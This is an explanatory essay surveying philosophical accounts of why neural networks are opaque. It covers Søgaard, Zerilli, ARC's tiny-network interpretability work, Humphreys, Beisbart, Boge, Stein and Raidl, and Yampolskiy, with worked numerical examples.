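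One of his transparent models is a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions learned from data. In his example, it sorts red cylinders and blue boxes into class 1, and red boxes and blue cylinders into class 0. His other transparent model is a Naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each property occurs in each class and combines the frequencies as if the properties were independent. Suppose there are 100 blocks in each class, and 90 blocks in class 1 and 50 in class 0 are boxes. A new box then has a 90/140, or 64 per cent, probability of belonging to class 1. A new cylinder has a 10/60, or 17 per cent, probability, so the classifier puts it in class 0. Anyone can see why it does so, and anyone with the training data can recalculate the numbers.

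Søgaard imagines a larger classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative and has a number for every word. For a 50-word review, we can say that four positive words outweighed two negative ones. At the same rate, a 10,000-word review would contain 800 positive words and 400 negative ones, and nobody could keep track of them all. A decision tree with a million nested questions would also be too large for us to follow. Size is therefore enough for inference-opacity but not for training-opacity, because every number in even a huge Naive Bayes classifier is a frequency that someone can count in the data.

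Continuity and nonlinearity turn out to be harmless by themselves. Naive Bayes already works with continuous probabilities, and decision trees are already nonlinear. The usual activation function is no stranger than an income tax with a tax-free allowance. To show that even a chain of such functions can be readable, Søgaard gives one with two steps:

$$f = \begin{cases} 3x+4 & \text{if } x > 30 \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad g = \begin{cases} 4f+3 & \text{if } f > 15 \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

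If $x$ is 15 or less, neither step changes it. Between 15 and 30, only the second step applies, and the result is $4x+3$. Above 30, both apply, which gives $4(3x+4)+3 = 12x+19$. So 10 stays 10, 20 becomes 83 and 40 becomes 499. A chain of a hundred steps would be much harder to follow, but Søgaard would attribute that difficulty to the number of steps.

He treats unlabelled neurons in the same way. Many scientific quantities combine others. Momentum, for instance, is mass times velocity, and mass is itself volume times density. A decision tree that uses mass is no less clear because mass is a compound quantity, and a neuron that combines two inputs is no more complicated than mass. A neuron that combines thousands of inputs may mean nothing to us, but that is because of the number of inputs.

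Unlike an average, the result of step-by-step training can depend on the order of the examples. Imagine a model with a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each training example. If the examples are 1 and then 3, the weight ends at 1.75. If they are 3 and then 1, it ends at 1.25. Søgaard argues that even a network with only two weights is training-opaque, because thousands or millions of examples have moved each weight in an order that nobody recorded. Some step-by-step algorithms don't depend on order. ID5R, for example, always builds the same decision tree from the same data.

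| Property added to a transparent model | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Parts without fixed meaning | No | No |
| Step-by-step training | No | Yes, if the result depends on the order of the data |

Søgaard gives an argument for the "no" in the bottom row. Training starts from random weights, so a network's starting weights could, by extreme luck, be exactly those that another network reached after long training. The two networks would be equally hard to understand, even though only one had been trained. This seems to conflict with Duede's view that we cannot know a network's algorithm because it developed during training. But training history affects only who knows the method at the outset, not what someone can find by inspecting the network.

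### Is it really the number of weights?

Size does not always make a model's individual decisions opaque. A balanced decision tree with a million end points reaches each decision through only about 20 questions. If a bank used it to refuse a loan, the applicant could read the complete reason on half a page, even though nobody could take in the whole tree. The tree is opaque by Søgaard's definition, which concerns why a model gives its outputs *in general*, but an applicant usually wants the reason for one decision. An ordinary neural network has no such short path to a decision, since nearly all its weights affect every answer.

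A model can also have a great many weights and still be simple. If a network has no activation functions, its layers collapse into one linear formula. With ten inputs and one output, that formula has ten multipliers and a constant, even if the network has a billion weights. Søgaard allows for something like this in a footnote, where he says that some designs need a million parameters to express what others express in a thousand. What defeats us is then the length of the shortest adequate description, and a count of the weights gives only an upper limit on that. (How short such a description can be is partly a mathematical question.)

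I think the same reasoning should apply to the "yes" for step-by-step training. Engineers can save the order of the data and replay the training exactly. A patient person could follow the whole process on paper if a two-weight network saw ten examples, but not if it saw ten million, because there would be too many steps. Søgaard attributes opacity to size when a chain of functions is too long to follow, so it is odd that he doesn't do the same when the training record is too long. Stein and Raidl look for the source of the difficulty in the dynamics of training instead.

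### Zerilli's three grades of access

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, gives nonlinearity a much larger role. He calls a system *tractable* if it consists of definite operations that a computer can carry out, which is true of every computer program. It is *intelligible* if an expert can inspect how it works piece by piece, and *fathomable* if a person can take in all of it at once. On his account, a small linear model is fathomable, a large linear model is intelligible but not fathomable, and deep networks, which are large and nonlinear, are only tractable.

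Søgaard replies with a counterexample that adds a rule to the block classifier. The rule outputs "confident" if the probability of class 1 is above 80 per cent or below 20 per cent, and "not confident" otherwise. A box, at 64 per cent, gets "not confident", and a cylinder, at 17 per cent, gets "confident". The rule is nonlinear, since very high and very low probabilities give the same answer, so by Zerilli's criterion it should be unintelligible, yet a child could apply it. Søgaard adds that engineers can generally translate a neural network into a decision tree. If networks are always unintelligible, the equivalent trees must be too, but those trees differ from intelligible ones only in size.

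Zerilli does not apply the criterion consistently either. His table lists random forests among the intelligible systems, although these large collections of decision trees that vote on the answer are nonlinear.

Still, he has a point. In a linear model, each input has the same effect whatever the other inputs are, so we can look up one number to see how the word "dreadful" affects a review's score. In a network, the effect can depend on all the other inputs. Even in the toy network that computes the distance between two numbers, raising the first number by 1 increases the output for (5, 3) but decreases it for (3, 5). Zerilli says that it is practically impossible to disentangle such interactions in a deep network. Whether we can study a model's parts separately seems a better test of its intelligibility than whether it is linear, and the confidence rule easily passes that test.

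Zerilli goes further and says that this makes the opacity of networks, in a sense, opacity "in principle". That doesn't follow, since something can be practically impossible today because the available tools are poor.

### A network with 432 weights

If interactions matter, then perhaps none of the five properties causes much opacity alone, but all five together do. Søgaard gives two replies to this objection. He first points out that many networks lack at least one of the properties. Some have no nonlinear activation functions, and others use weights with only two possible values. His second reply is that all the relevant networks are large, have unlabelled parts and learn step by step, but the same is true of online random forests, which update their trees as new data arrive and which people usually consider transparent.

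This example is awkward for him. If size is enough for inference-opacity, a large online random forest must be opaque too, and he says only that small ones are not. Also, a network without activation functions reduces to one linear formula, which suggests that nonlinearity does contribute something to the opacity of a large network.

His other, better reply is that he has found no example in the literature of a small model that experts could not explain, however strange its parts or training. He therefore proposes as a "bold empirical hypothesis" that no small model is inference-opaque, though he admits that he cannot prove it.

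The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, has since provided a good test with *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. Each network learned a simple task, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The networks for this task read the numbers one at a time and update a few middle neurons after each. ARC considers a network explained when someone can work out from its weights how often it will be right, without just running it on many examples and counting.

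The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 weights and only has to pick the smaller of two numbers. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. The researchers divided all possible pairs of numbers into six regions, and within each region the network behaves like a simple linear formula. The error rate they calculated from these formulas was very close to the measured one. They could also write by hand a version that never errs. Its two middle neurons hold the amounts by which each number exceeds the other, as in the toy network for distances.

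The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC believes that it more or less fully understands this network. The one after that has 432 weights, takes ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Despite substantial effort, the researchers worked out the rough roles of only five of its sixteen middle neurons. One holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number has raised that maximum. The researchers could not account for the other eleven, most of which have denser connections. However, they used what they had learned to build a different network, with 22 middle neurons, that is right 99 per cent of the time. They therefore know a good method for the task, but only part of the method the trained network uses.

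This does not quite refute Søgaard. ARC's standard of explanation is stricter than his, and someone might be able to explain why the network generally gives the answers it does without being able to calculate its accuracy. He also never says what size counts as small. The 432 weights would fit on a page, but nobody could hold them all in short-term memory, the limit he appeals to when discussing the film reviews.

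If he replies that way, though, he has to explain why a Naive Bayes classifier with 432 numbers is so much easier to understand. We could go down its list of words and see at once what each number does. ARC's account of the difficulty suggests that the difference comes from nonlinear steps. Checking the linear regions one by one worked for the network with 10 weights, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of successive nonlinear steps. I think this favours a mixed view, on which size is the main cause of inference-opacity but the interactions between nonlinear parts determine how small a model has to be before people can understand it. For a typical network, the limit may currently be a few hundred weights.

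### Short summaries and faithful ones

If networks are opaque because they are too big, then a good summary should help. Søgaard compares the problem to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*. A one-page summary has to leave things out, and a half-page summary has to leave out more. Research on automatic summarising has also found that the more freely a summary condenses its source, the more unsupported sentences it tends to contain. A smaller model that stands in for a network faces the same trade-off between brevity and faithfulness, which Søgaard writes as a quantity to minimise:

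$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\left(y_i^{a},\, y_i^{o}\right) + \lambda \lVert \theta_a \rVert_0$$

Here $y_i^{o}$ is the original network's output for the $i$-th of $n$ inputs, $y_i^{a}$ is the smaller model's output for the same input, and $\ell$ measures the difference between the two outputs. The last term counts the smaller model's non-zero weights, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each.

Suppose that, over 1,000 inputs, a model with 5 weights disagrees with the network 80 times and a model with 200 weights disagrees 10 times. If each disagreement adds 1 to a model's total and each weight adds 0.1, the totals are 80.5 and 30, so the larger model is the better summary. If each weight adds 1, the totals are 85 and 210, so the smaller one is better. Someone has to choose the penalty for each weight, and a regulator might reasonably choose a lower one than a customer would. The formula is attractive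 because machine learning already has a well-developed theory of such trade-offs, and Søgaard hopes it will yield provable guarantees about explanations.

Existing methods tend to produce something either faithful to the network or simple enough for a person to understand, but not both. Engineers can often delete 19 out of every 20 weights in a network with little loss of performance, but that still leaves 50,000 out of a million, or 3.5 billion out of 70 billion. Heatmaps are simple enough for anyone to read, but studies have found them unreliable. Engineers can also train a small network to imitate a large one, and Søgaard takes the success of this technique as evidence that much smaller models can often summarise the behaviour of very large ones. Even if that is right, a much smaller model can still be far too big for a person to understand.

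A more serious problem is that the formula compares outputs, whereas a faithful explanation has to match how the network produces them. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters 2022) describes a system that predicts whether released prisoners will reoffend. Suppose that the system relies on ethnicity, and that ethnicity is correlated with age in the records. A summary that describes it as relying on age would then agree with many of its outputs. The summary could score well on Søgaard's formula while hiding the reliance on ethnicity, which is what a court would most want to know about. Testing the summary on people whose age and ethnicity do not follow the usual pattern would expose the error, but only if somebody thought to run that test.

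"The distance between two numbers" is completely faithful to the toy network's results and much shorter than a list of its weights. This is a counterexample to Cynthia Rudin's objection to explanations of this sort, which is that a completely faithful one would be the original model, so nobody would need the original. Large networks may not have descriptions like that.

Søgaard expects training-opacity to be much harder to reduce. He compares asking how a network came to have its weights to asking how someone became who they are. The weights affect one another's changes at every step, so a summary of training for $n$ weights and $m$ batches of data would have to cover about $m \times n^2$ interactions. For a million weights and a million batches, that is a billion billion interactions.

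One could ignore the training history and try to predict the final weights from, say, 50 general characteristics of the data. That would leave 50 million relationships to describe, far fewer but still too many, and the description would omit how training produced those weights. One could also try to identify which training examples influenced a given answer, but Søgaard considers such attributions generally unreliable. Two networks with different starting weights will learn from different examples even if they train on the same data in the same order, because an example changes a network only to the extent that the network gets it wrong at that moment.

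### The doctor and the bushy eyebrows

Opacity matters in practice only if something more transparent could be used instead, and the alternative to a network is often a person. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, who has treated many patients with sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. By coincidence, all of them had bushy eyebrows. A new patient, Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, complains of shallow and infrequent breathing at night. Mary keeps looking at his eyebrows before she diagnoses apnea. Eric suspects that she based the diagnosis on them and complains to the health authority, which would need some way to find out whether he is right.

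Asking Mary may not help, since she may be unaware of the bias and may have forgotten the patients she picked it up from. Brain scans can't yet show her reasoning, and even a complete record of her neurons would be too complicated to understand. By contrast, engineers can print out every calculation a network performs and, if they keep the records, every step of its training. Søgaard concludes that networks are in practice less opaque than people.

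His conclusion is more about access than understanding. By his own argument, a network remains inference-opaque even if its billion calculations are printed out. Access is still very useful, because the health authority could show a network the same thousand patients with and without bushy eyebrows and count how often the diagnosis changed. It could not do that with Mary, who would remember the patients and probably guess what the test was for.

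The limits of self-knowledge also matter to the debate about double standards. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics ask too much of automated decisions because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Supporters of this view often cite experiments on "choice blindness". In one, people chose which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, and the experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Most did not notice, and they sincerely explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected. Supporters argue that if people invent their reasons after the event, it should be enough for AI systems to offer plausible reasons too.

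Peters later appealed to the opacity of human minds in the reply to Koskinen, but argued in 2022 that the two cases are not equal. When people give a reason, they also commit themselves to it, and others will criticise them if they don't act accordingly. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience will have to explain herself if she hires an equally inexperienced one the next day. So even if that was not why she rejected the first applicant, it may well guide her later decisions. In follow-ups to the experiment with the faces, participants tended to stick to the choice they had wrongly believed was theirs and had given reasons for. A similar study of political opinions found that the change could last at least a week, especially among people who had justified their supposed view.

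The programs Peters has in mind explain a separate network and have no such effect on it. If one of them reports that the network uses age when it actually uses ethnicity, the network will keep using ethnicity until a programmer notices. Peters also observes that experts' quick intuitions often come from rules that their profession had examined and that they once learned consciously, though the same process can instil prejudices.

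Peters claims only that people are *sometimes* more transparent, and the argument supports no more than that. It concerns future decisions, so Eric can't use it to learn why Mary diagnosed him. It may not help the next patient either. If Mary sincerely cites shallow breathing and nobody suspects that the eyebrows influenced her, she has no reason to correct herself. Peters takes the rarity of complaints about inconsistency as a sign that people mostly live up to their stated reasons, but a bias like this shows up only when somebody compares many cases. At the time of writing, Peters knew of no study that had tested whether people's explanations predict their later decisions better than AI explanations predict a network's.

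Chatbots complicate the contrast, because a reason a chatbot writes becomes part of the text from which it produces its next words. The reason can influence the rest of the conversation, but it doesn't change the weights, so by itself it has no effect on how the chatbot responds to the next person. Peters worries that people will trust an AI system's reasons because they are used to reasons that bind the person who gives them. If a recruiter tells a rejected applicant that he needs two more years of experience, he can come back in two years and hold her to it. If a program gives him the same reason for a network's decision, he may spend two years gaining experience even though experience had no effect on that decision.

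## The view that some opacity can never be removed

Several philosophers think that smaller models and better summaries can reduce opacity only so far, because part of it comes from human nature or the way networks learn rather than from size. The idea is older than today's networks. Humphreys developed it for computer simulations, in which scientists write the equations themselves and no training takes place.

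### Science at a speed no human can follow

The philosophers Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had argued that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. Humphreys replied that before the 1940s, scientists had no way to get from a theory to its results through automated steps that people could not follow. Now they do this daily. Most simulations involve computations so fast and complex that "no human or group of humans can in practice reproduce or understand" them, but people still have to decide whether to believe the results. Humphreys called this the anthropocentric predicament, the problem of how we can understand and evaluate methods that exceed our own abilities.

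A post on the blog Crooked Timber (2026) applies the idea to language models and adds a time limit. A process is opaque, in this sense, if the person responsible for a decision cannot follow the steps from input to output in time to use them. Neither users nor engineers can do that for a chatbot's answer, and according to the post they probably could not always do it afterwards either. The time limit makes the claim easier to defend but less worrying, because a process that cannot be understood in time may still be understood later, just as investigators may need a year to find out why an aircraft crashed.

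### What "no human can" might mean

It matters whether the claim that no human can follow a computation is about one person or a group, with or without tools, in practice or in principle. At one multiplication per second, one person would need about 2,200 years to work out the next word by hand for the language model with 70 billion weights. A million people who shared the multiplications perfectly would need about 19 hours. So a large group could reproduce one word of the model's output, although no member would know more than a tiny part of the calculation. Even a million people could not train the model, because running a trillion word fragments through it would take them more than two billion years, not counting the work of adjusting the weights.

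Tools also change the answer, because a computer can store every number in a calculation, check every multiplication and search the record for the steps that made the most difference. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) recalls a similar dispute about the computer proof of the four-colour theorem. One philosopher said that no mathematician could survey the proof, and Paul Teller replied that its authors *had* surveyed it, with a computer's help.

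Humphreys argues only that people cannot follow every step in practice, and he distrusts arguments about what is possible in principle. When one author wrote that people could in principle work out any simulation without a computer, Humphreys called this a "philosophical fantasy". A weather forecast that arrives after the weather is useless, so what matters for science is what people can do in practice. That is reasonable, but it limits his conclusion, because showing that people cannot follow every step with the tools they have does not show that they never could with better ones.

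| Who cannot follow every step? | Does Humphreys' argument support this? |
|---|---|
| One unaided person, in practice | Yes |
| An unaided group, in practice | Yes, for most simulations and for the training of large networks |
| People with computers, in practice | Only if having a computer check a step does not count as knowing it |
| Anyone at all, in principle | No |

Frigg and Reiss suggested that mathematicians might one day discover functions that solve a simulation's equations exactly, and Humphreys agreed that the opacity of the relation between the model and its application would then disappear. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to a billion shows why. A computer that adds them one at a time goes through about a billion steps, which would take a person more than 30 years at one per second. Anyone who knows the formula $n(n+1)/2$ gets 500,000,000,500,000,000 almost immediately and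 can see why it is right. The long calculation is still too long to follow, but nobody needs to follow it. The limit that human nature sets on how many steps we can take doesn't determine whether there is a shorter way to the same answer.

### Susan, who knows every step

Beisbart thinks Humphreys' definition is unclear about which elements of a process people have to know, and that clarifying it leads to a dilemma. If the relevant elements are large, such as the state of the simulated atmosphere at a given time, a scientist can know them all, so the simulation isn't opaque. If they are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters.

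Beisbart argues that the definition is also too narrow, because somebody could know all the elements and still lack understanding. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every computation in a simulation and has checked that each is correct. She knows, for example, that a certain variable was above 1 at one step, and that at the previous step it was above 0.8 and two other variables were each above 0.1. But she may not know that the second fact is the *reason* for the first, or what would have happened if one of the values had been different.

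Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who makes much the same point. If a computer followed every molecule in a glass of water, we would have a mountain of computer tape and no idea how to find the water's temperature or turbulence in it. A complete printout of a language model's calculations would leave us in a similar position.

Beisbart therefore returns to the ordinary meaning of the word and defines opacity as a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. A method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Beisbart objects to defining opacity in terms of impossibility because that would make it impossible to overcome, whereas a difficulty can vary in size and may shrink.

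For example, the British climate model HadCM3 predicted that the average sea level would rise by 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. One could try to explain this figure by the computer's electrical state or its calculations, but both explanations are far too detailed for a person to know. A third explanation is that the simulated oceans and atmosphere started in a certain state and followed certain laws. Tests give good reason to think that the program solved the equations correctly, and scientists can know this explanation without much trouble. Understanding the figure is harder, because it includes being able to say how it would change if, say, the model treated clouds differently.

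Beisbart writes only about simulations, but the three explanations suggest what is missing in a trained network. Like a simulation, a network has an electrical state and a series of calculations. It initially lacks the third, manageable explanation, because nobody programmed it to represent things like oceans or clouds. If researchers could find an equivalent explanation for a network, the network would become less opaque by Beisbart's definition, even though nobody would have followed any more of the steps.

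### A limit of unknown height

In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro keeps Humphreys' definitions but argues that opacity comes in degrees. A process can become less opaque to someone over time, or be less opaque to one person than to another. Essential opacity then becomes the level, set by people's own abilities, below which they cannot reduce a process's opacity however much they learn about it.

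This makes the claim that some opacity can never be removed much easier to satisfy than it sounds. Humphreys' definition requires knowledge of every relevant element, so even if researchers understood a network's method, could predict its mistakes and knew how to correct them, the network would still count as essentially opaque if they could never know a single relevant detail. Few people would care about opacity that slight. The claim becomes important only if people could never learn what they need for a medical diagnosis or a safety inspection, and we can't tell from the definition where the limit is. San Pedro mostly leaves aside how to measure degrees of opacity.

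San Pedro is more interested in whether scientists can turn a process into a less opaque one that does the same job. Søgaard's search for smaller models is based on this idea, and the formula for adding up whole numbers is a clear example of it.

### How a network learned and what it learned

The philosopher Florian Boge argues that deep networks are opaque in a way that simulations are not. Doboszewski and Elder summarise his view as a distinction between *how* a network learns and *what* it learns. How it learns is the process by which training changes the network in response to data. Boge thinks this process is opaque in the same way as a simulation, because the computation is complicated. What it learns is the set of patterns in the data that the trained network relies on.

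A climate modeller writes her ideas about oceans, ice and clouds into a program. The results may surprise her, but they follow from what she put in. A neural network is instead trained on data, and training picks out whatever patterns lower the loss, including ones that no scientist has thought of. This is why Boge considers opacity about the "what" special to deep learning.

His main example comes from particle physics. In 2014 Pierre Baldi and colleagues trained several kinds of program to separate signs of new particles from background noise in simulated collisions. They gave the programs basic measurements, such as the momentum of each particle track, and in some tests also quantities that physicists calculate from them, such as the mass of a particle that had decayed before reaching the detector. The calculated quantities helped the simpler programs a lot but the deep network only a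 little, so the network had apparently found much of the same information on its own.

Either kind of opacity can be reduced without reducing the other. In 2018 Chang and colleagues investigated which physical quantities a network used to detect a hypothetical particle. They adjusted the data to remove the information carried by one quantity and measured how much worse the network did. In one version of the task, removing the information about mass was enough to reduce the network to guessing. In another, the network still had some success until they also removed the information about a quantity related to the particles' angles. The physicists found out what the network used without following its training. Other researchers have studied the stages of training on arbitrary patterns of dots, which may show how networks learn but not what a network has learned about particles.

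These experiments count against the idea that the "what" must stay hidden. Boge replies that they worked because the physicists already knew which quantities to test. In a real discovery, nobody may have the right concept yet. Michael Faraday needed about two decades to fully develop the idea of magnetic lines of force, and the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, surprised the physicists who discovered it. Boge expects that a network sorting unlabeled data could find traces of something equally unexpected that physicists couldn't make sense of. This may well happen, which is a reason to expect understanding to lag behind discovery, perhaps by decades. But Faraday did eventually develop his concept, so the lag need not be permanent.

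Humphreys came to hold a similar view of deep networks. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti 2026) describes Humphreys's later idea of "representational opacity", which arises because the computer, not a person, constructs a network's internal representations. In psychiatry, for example, researchers used to choose which properties of a brain scan a program should consider, such as the thickness of the cortex. A deep network forms its own combinations of pixels, and a psychiatrist may be unable to tell whether they correspond to anything in her field. Humphreys feared that this would push scientists out of their own science. Ratti thinks this is too pessimistic, because scientists still control other important parts of the work and control comes in degrees.

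Boge also stresses that nobody assigns meanings to a network's weights the way a physicist assigns them to the symbols in an equation. Søgaard's counterexamples, such as the decision tree that uses mass, suggest that missing labels alone do little harm. Someone who trained the toy network for distances would get unnamed middle neurons but could name them within minutes.

Researchers also disagree about how much a network's opacity prevents scientists from using it to understand the *world*. Doboszewski and Elder cite Emily Sullivan, who instead blames "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. If dermatologists know from other research why certain skin changes indicate cancer, a network that detects those changes can add to their understanding even if nobody can follow its calculations. Helen Meskhidze argues that cosmologists gain understanding from opaque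 networks because they use them alongside simulations whose physics they know. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart tries to resolve the controversy by asking under what conditions deep networks can give people explanatory understanding.

### Training as a complex system

Stein and Raidl focus on how networks learn, and they make the strongest case that some opacity is permanent. They use "learning opacity" to mean any lack of understanding of how the weights change during training and what happens along the way. Training has surprised even the people who design networks. Some networks memorise their training examples and only much later, with no change in the procedure, begin to get new examples right, a phenomenon called grokking. Others fit even the errors in their training data and still do well on new cases.

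Stein and Raidl propose treating training as a dynamical system, the kind of mathematical model that scientists use for the weather or for animal populations. Such a model has a state and a rule for how the state changes. In training, the state is the full list of weights, the rule is gradient descent, and the training data serve as the environment. Stein and Raidl find that training has three of the features that researchers have identified as making complex natural systems hard to understand: sensitivity to the starting state, feedback and sensitivity to the environment.

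Their illustration of sensitivity to the starting state is a simple formula from population biology:

$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is the size of a population in generation $n$, on a scale from 0 to 1. A population that starts at 0.51 is at about 0.53 after ten generations, while one that starts at 0.52 is at about 0.996. The rule is simple, but a small error in the first measurement soon makes a forecast useless.

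In neural networks, the method of drawing the starting weights at random matters more than the exact weights drawn. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio compared methods that differed only in how widely they spread the weights. With the hyperbolic tangent, a common activation function, the choice of method changed the error rate on new examples by up to 12 percentage points. They traced part of the problem to saturated neurons, whose inputs fall where the function is almost flat. The hyperbolic tangent is steep around zero, but at an input of 3 its slope is only about a hundredth of its slope at 0, so a weight leading into a neuron with that input moves about a hundredth as far in each training step. If many neurons start in the flat region, training becomes very slow or fails.

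This kind of sensitivity is a problem for weather forecasters because they can't measure the atmosphere exactly. Stein and Raidl acknowledge that machine-learning researchers don't have that problem, since they know every starting weight and can rerun the training. But the researchers lack *pragmatic understanding*, the ability to tell roughly how a process will go without calculating it in full, and to steer it. They often guess which method to use for setting the starting weights.

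The example also shows that such understanding can grow. Saturation explains why some methods of setting the starting weights fail, and anyone who knows about it can predict the failure without training the network. The 2015 paper by He and colleagues, which reported a network that learned from one set of starting weights but not another, also derived a formula for how widely to spread the weights. Deep-learning software now offers that formula as a standard option. Training is as sensitive to its starting weights as before, but engineers understand part of that sensitivity and can avoid its worst effects.

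The second feature, feedback, means that how each weight changes next depends on all the others. Stein and Raidl compare this to predators and prey. The number of rabbits limits how often a fox can catch one, and every catch reduces the number of rabbits. Because of such loops, scientists usually can't find a formula for what each animal will do. Stein and Raidl suspect that feedback is also why nobody has a useful theory of how each weight in a realistic network changes. Researchers have to run experiments and generalise from them, with the usual problems of statistics. Stein and Raidl cite a 2024 study by Herrmann and colleagues, which found that experimenters tend to favour the results they hope for, test little besides performance, use poorly defined concepts and overstate how reliable their statistics are. As a result, other researchers have failed to reproduce some findings.

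None of that has to be permanent. Medicine has corrected some of the same bad habits. Ecologists can describe the rise and fall of the fox and rabbit *populations* with two short equations, as Stein and Raidl mention in a footnote, and something similar may work for training. Stein and Raidl cite a 2025 paper by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues for the lack of a workable theory. Cohen and colleagues found that the exact path of the weights is hard to analyse because it oscillates, but that a smoothed version is much easier. They derived equations for the smoothed path that accurately predicted long stretches of training in their experiments.

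The third feature is sensitivity to the training data and their order. Some ants forage all day in mild weather but pause at noon when it is hot, so a biologist who watched them only in spring would get their habits wrong. In 2009 Bengio and colleagues trained a network to recognise rectangles, ellipses and triangles. They showed it easy cases first, such as squares and circles, then more varied shapes, and how well it did on new shapes depended on when they switched.

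Explanations of training may therefore hold only for particular data, which would leave researchers with many separate explanations instead of a general theory. Stein and Raidl leave this question open because they know of no study that has tested whether such explanations carry over from one dataset to another.

Stein and Raidl's most striking example comes from a 2017 paper by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang. A change to a single training image, too slight for anyone to see, reversed a network's answers on 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl conclude that in some cases nobody can foresee important effects of the training data just by looking at the data. That is true, but Koh and Liang could foresee a good deal by calculation. They worked out which change to the image would do the most damage, then retrained the last layer of the network and confirmed the effect. Retraining only the last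 layer made their problem much easier, and the same calculation is less reliable when all the layers change.

### Exact paths and general patterns

Stein and Raidl conclude from these three features that some sources of opacity may be irreducible. A network could not learn as it does if its parts did not respond to the starting weights, to one another's changes and to the data, so removing these features would mean giving up this kind of learning. Trying to reduce opacity in any way other than building interpretable systems from the start "might be a pipe dream".

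The conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Even if a feature that makes a system hard to understand can't be removed, people can still come to understand the system. Meteorologists can't make the atmosphere less sensitive to small changes or say whether it will rain on a certain street six weeks from now, but they can explain why hurricanes form over warm water and why winters are colder than summers. Stein and Raidl seem to accept this, since they suggest that studying training at a coarser level might be promising.

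Their argument doesn't rule out exact reconstruction either. Engineers who keep the records can replay a training run, although differences in hardware and rounding can interfere. The three features make it unlikely that anyone could work out all the final weights of a large network exactly without doing something close to the full calculation. That limit could well be permanent. It would matter to someone who wanted to know why the 40-billionth weight is 0.013, but most people who want to understand training are asking why it failed, or why the network learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks.

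Stein and Raidl also hold that learning opacity comes from the structure of the learning process, not from cognitive limitation. This is hard to reconcile with their own account of pragmatic understanding, which concerns what a scientist can foresee *without* exact calculation. A being that could calculate the training of a large network in its head would not need to guess which starting weights to use. So although the process is complicated for everyone, how opaque it is still depends on who is trying to understand it.

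Even if nobody could explain how training produced a network's weights, people might still understand the finished network, as they could understand the toy network after losing all record of its training.

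## The view that advanced AI is unexplainable, incomprehensible and unpredictable

Roman Yampolskiy doubts that people could fully understand even a finished network, if it were advanced enough. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues that some decisions of a superintelligence, an AI smarter than any person, will have no explanation that is both accurate and understandable. In a companion paper, he argues that nobody can foresee all of its decisions. He exempts simple programs, such as one that plays noughts and crosses, and places other systems on a spectrum between these and superintelligence.

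Stein and Raidl wrote only that some opacity may be irreducible, but Yampolskiy presents his arguments as impossibility results like those of mathematics, which no later research could overturn. His arguments therefore have to prove their conclusions, not just make them plausible.

### Two definitions with one meaning

Yampolskiy calls a decision unexplainable if nobody can explain it in a way that is both "100% accurate" and comprehensible. He calls it incomprehensible if no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of it. He describes these as complementary results, one about giving explanations and the other about receiving them.

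As worded, though, they are almost the same. If no explanation is both accurate and comprehensible, then every accurate explanation is incomprehensible, and the reverse also holds. With $A(e)$ for "explanation $e$ is fully accurate" and $C(e)$ for "people can comprehend $e$", logic makes the two statements equivalent:

$$\neg\exists e\,\big(A(e)\land C(e)\big)\iff\forall e\,\big(A(e)\rightarrow\neg C(e)\big)$$

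They can come apart only if "comprehensible" means something less than complete understanding, or means comprehensible to another machine.

Yampolskiy's abstract suggests a more useful distinction between decisions that an advanced AI could not explain accurately and decisions that it could explain but people would not understand. On this reading, a system is unexplainable if no accurate account of it is simpler than the system itself, which depends only on the system. It is incomprehensible if an accurate account exists but no human can understand it, so incomprehensibility also depends on people.

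A system can be comprehensible without being explainable, or the reverse. A program that stores the results of 20 coin tosses and reports whichever one the user asks for probably has no account simpler than the list of results, but anyone can read that list. If a network with 70 billion weights had an accurate account a tenth as long, it would be explainable, but reading the account's 7 billion numbers at one a second would take about 220 years.

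### A loan refusal with 100 causes

Yampolskiy's main example of unexplainability is a network that decides on loans from 100 facts about each applicant. If the bank gives an applicant all 100 facts and the network's weights, the applicant has a copy of the network but learns nothing from it. If the bank reports only the one or two most important facts, the explanation is easy to follow but, according to Yampolskiy, inaccurate. The other facts also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them.

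He gives no numbers, but a simple points system shows what he means. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose total is below zero. An applicant loses 30 points for her credit history and 20 for a short employment record, and gains 0.4 points on each of the other 98 facts, or 39.2 altogether. Her total is −10.8, so the bank refuses her and cites her credit history and employment. Another applicant has the same record on both but gains 0.6 points on each of the other facts. His total is 8.8, so he gets the loan, even though the reasons the bank gave her apply equally to him.

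But if instead no applicant can gain more than 0.5 points on any of the 98 facts, those facts can add at most 49 points in total, which is not enough to make up for the 50 lost. The bank can then truthfully tell the first applicant that it refuses everybody with her credit history and employment record. This explanation mentions only two of the 100 facts, but it is completely accurate about why she was bound to fail, even though the other 98 affected her total.

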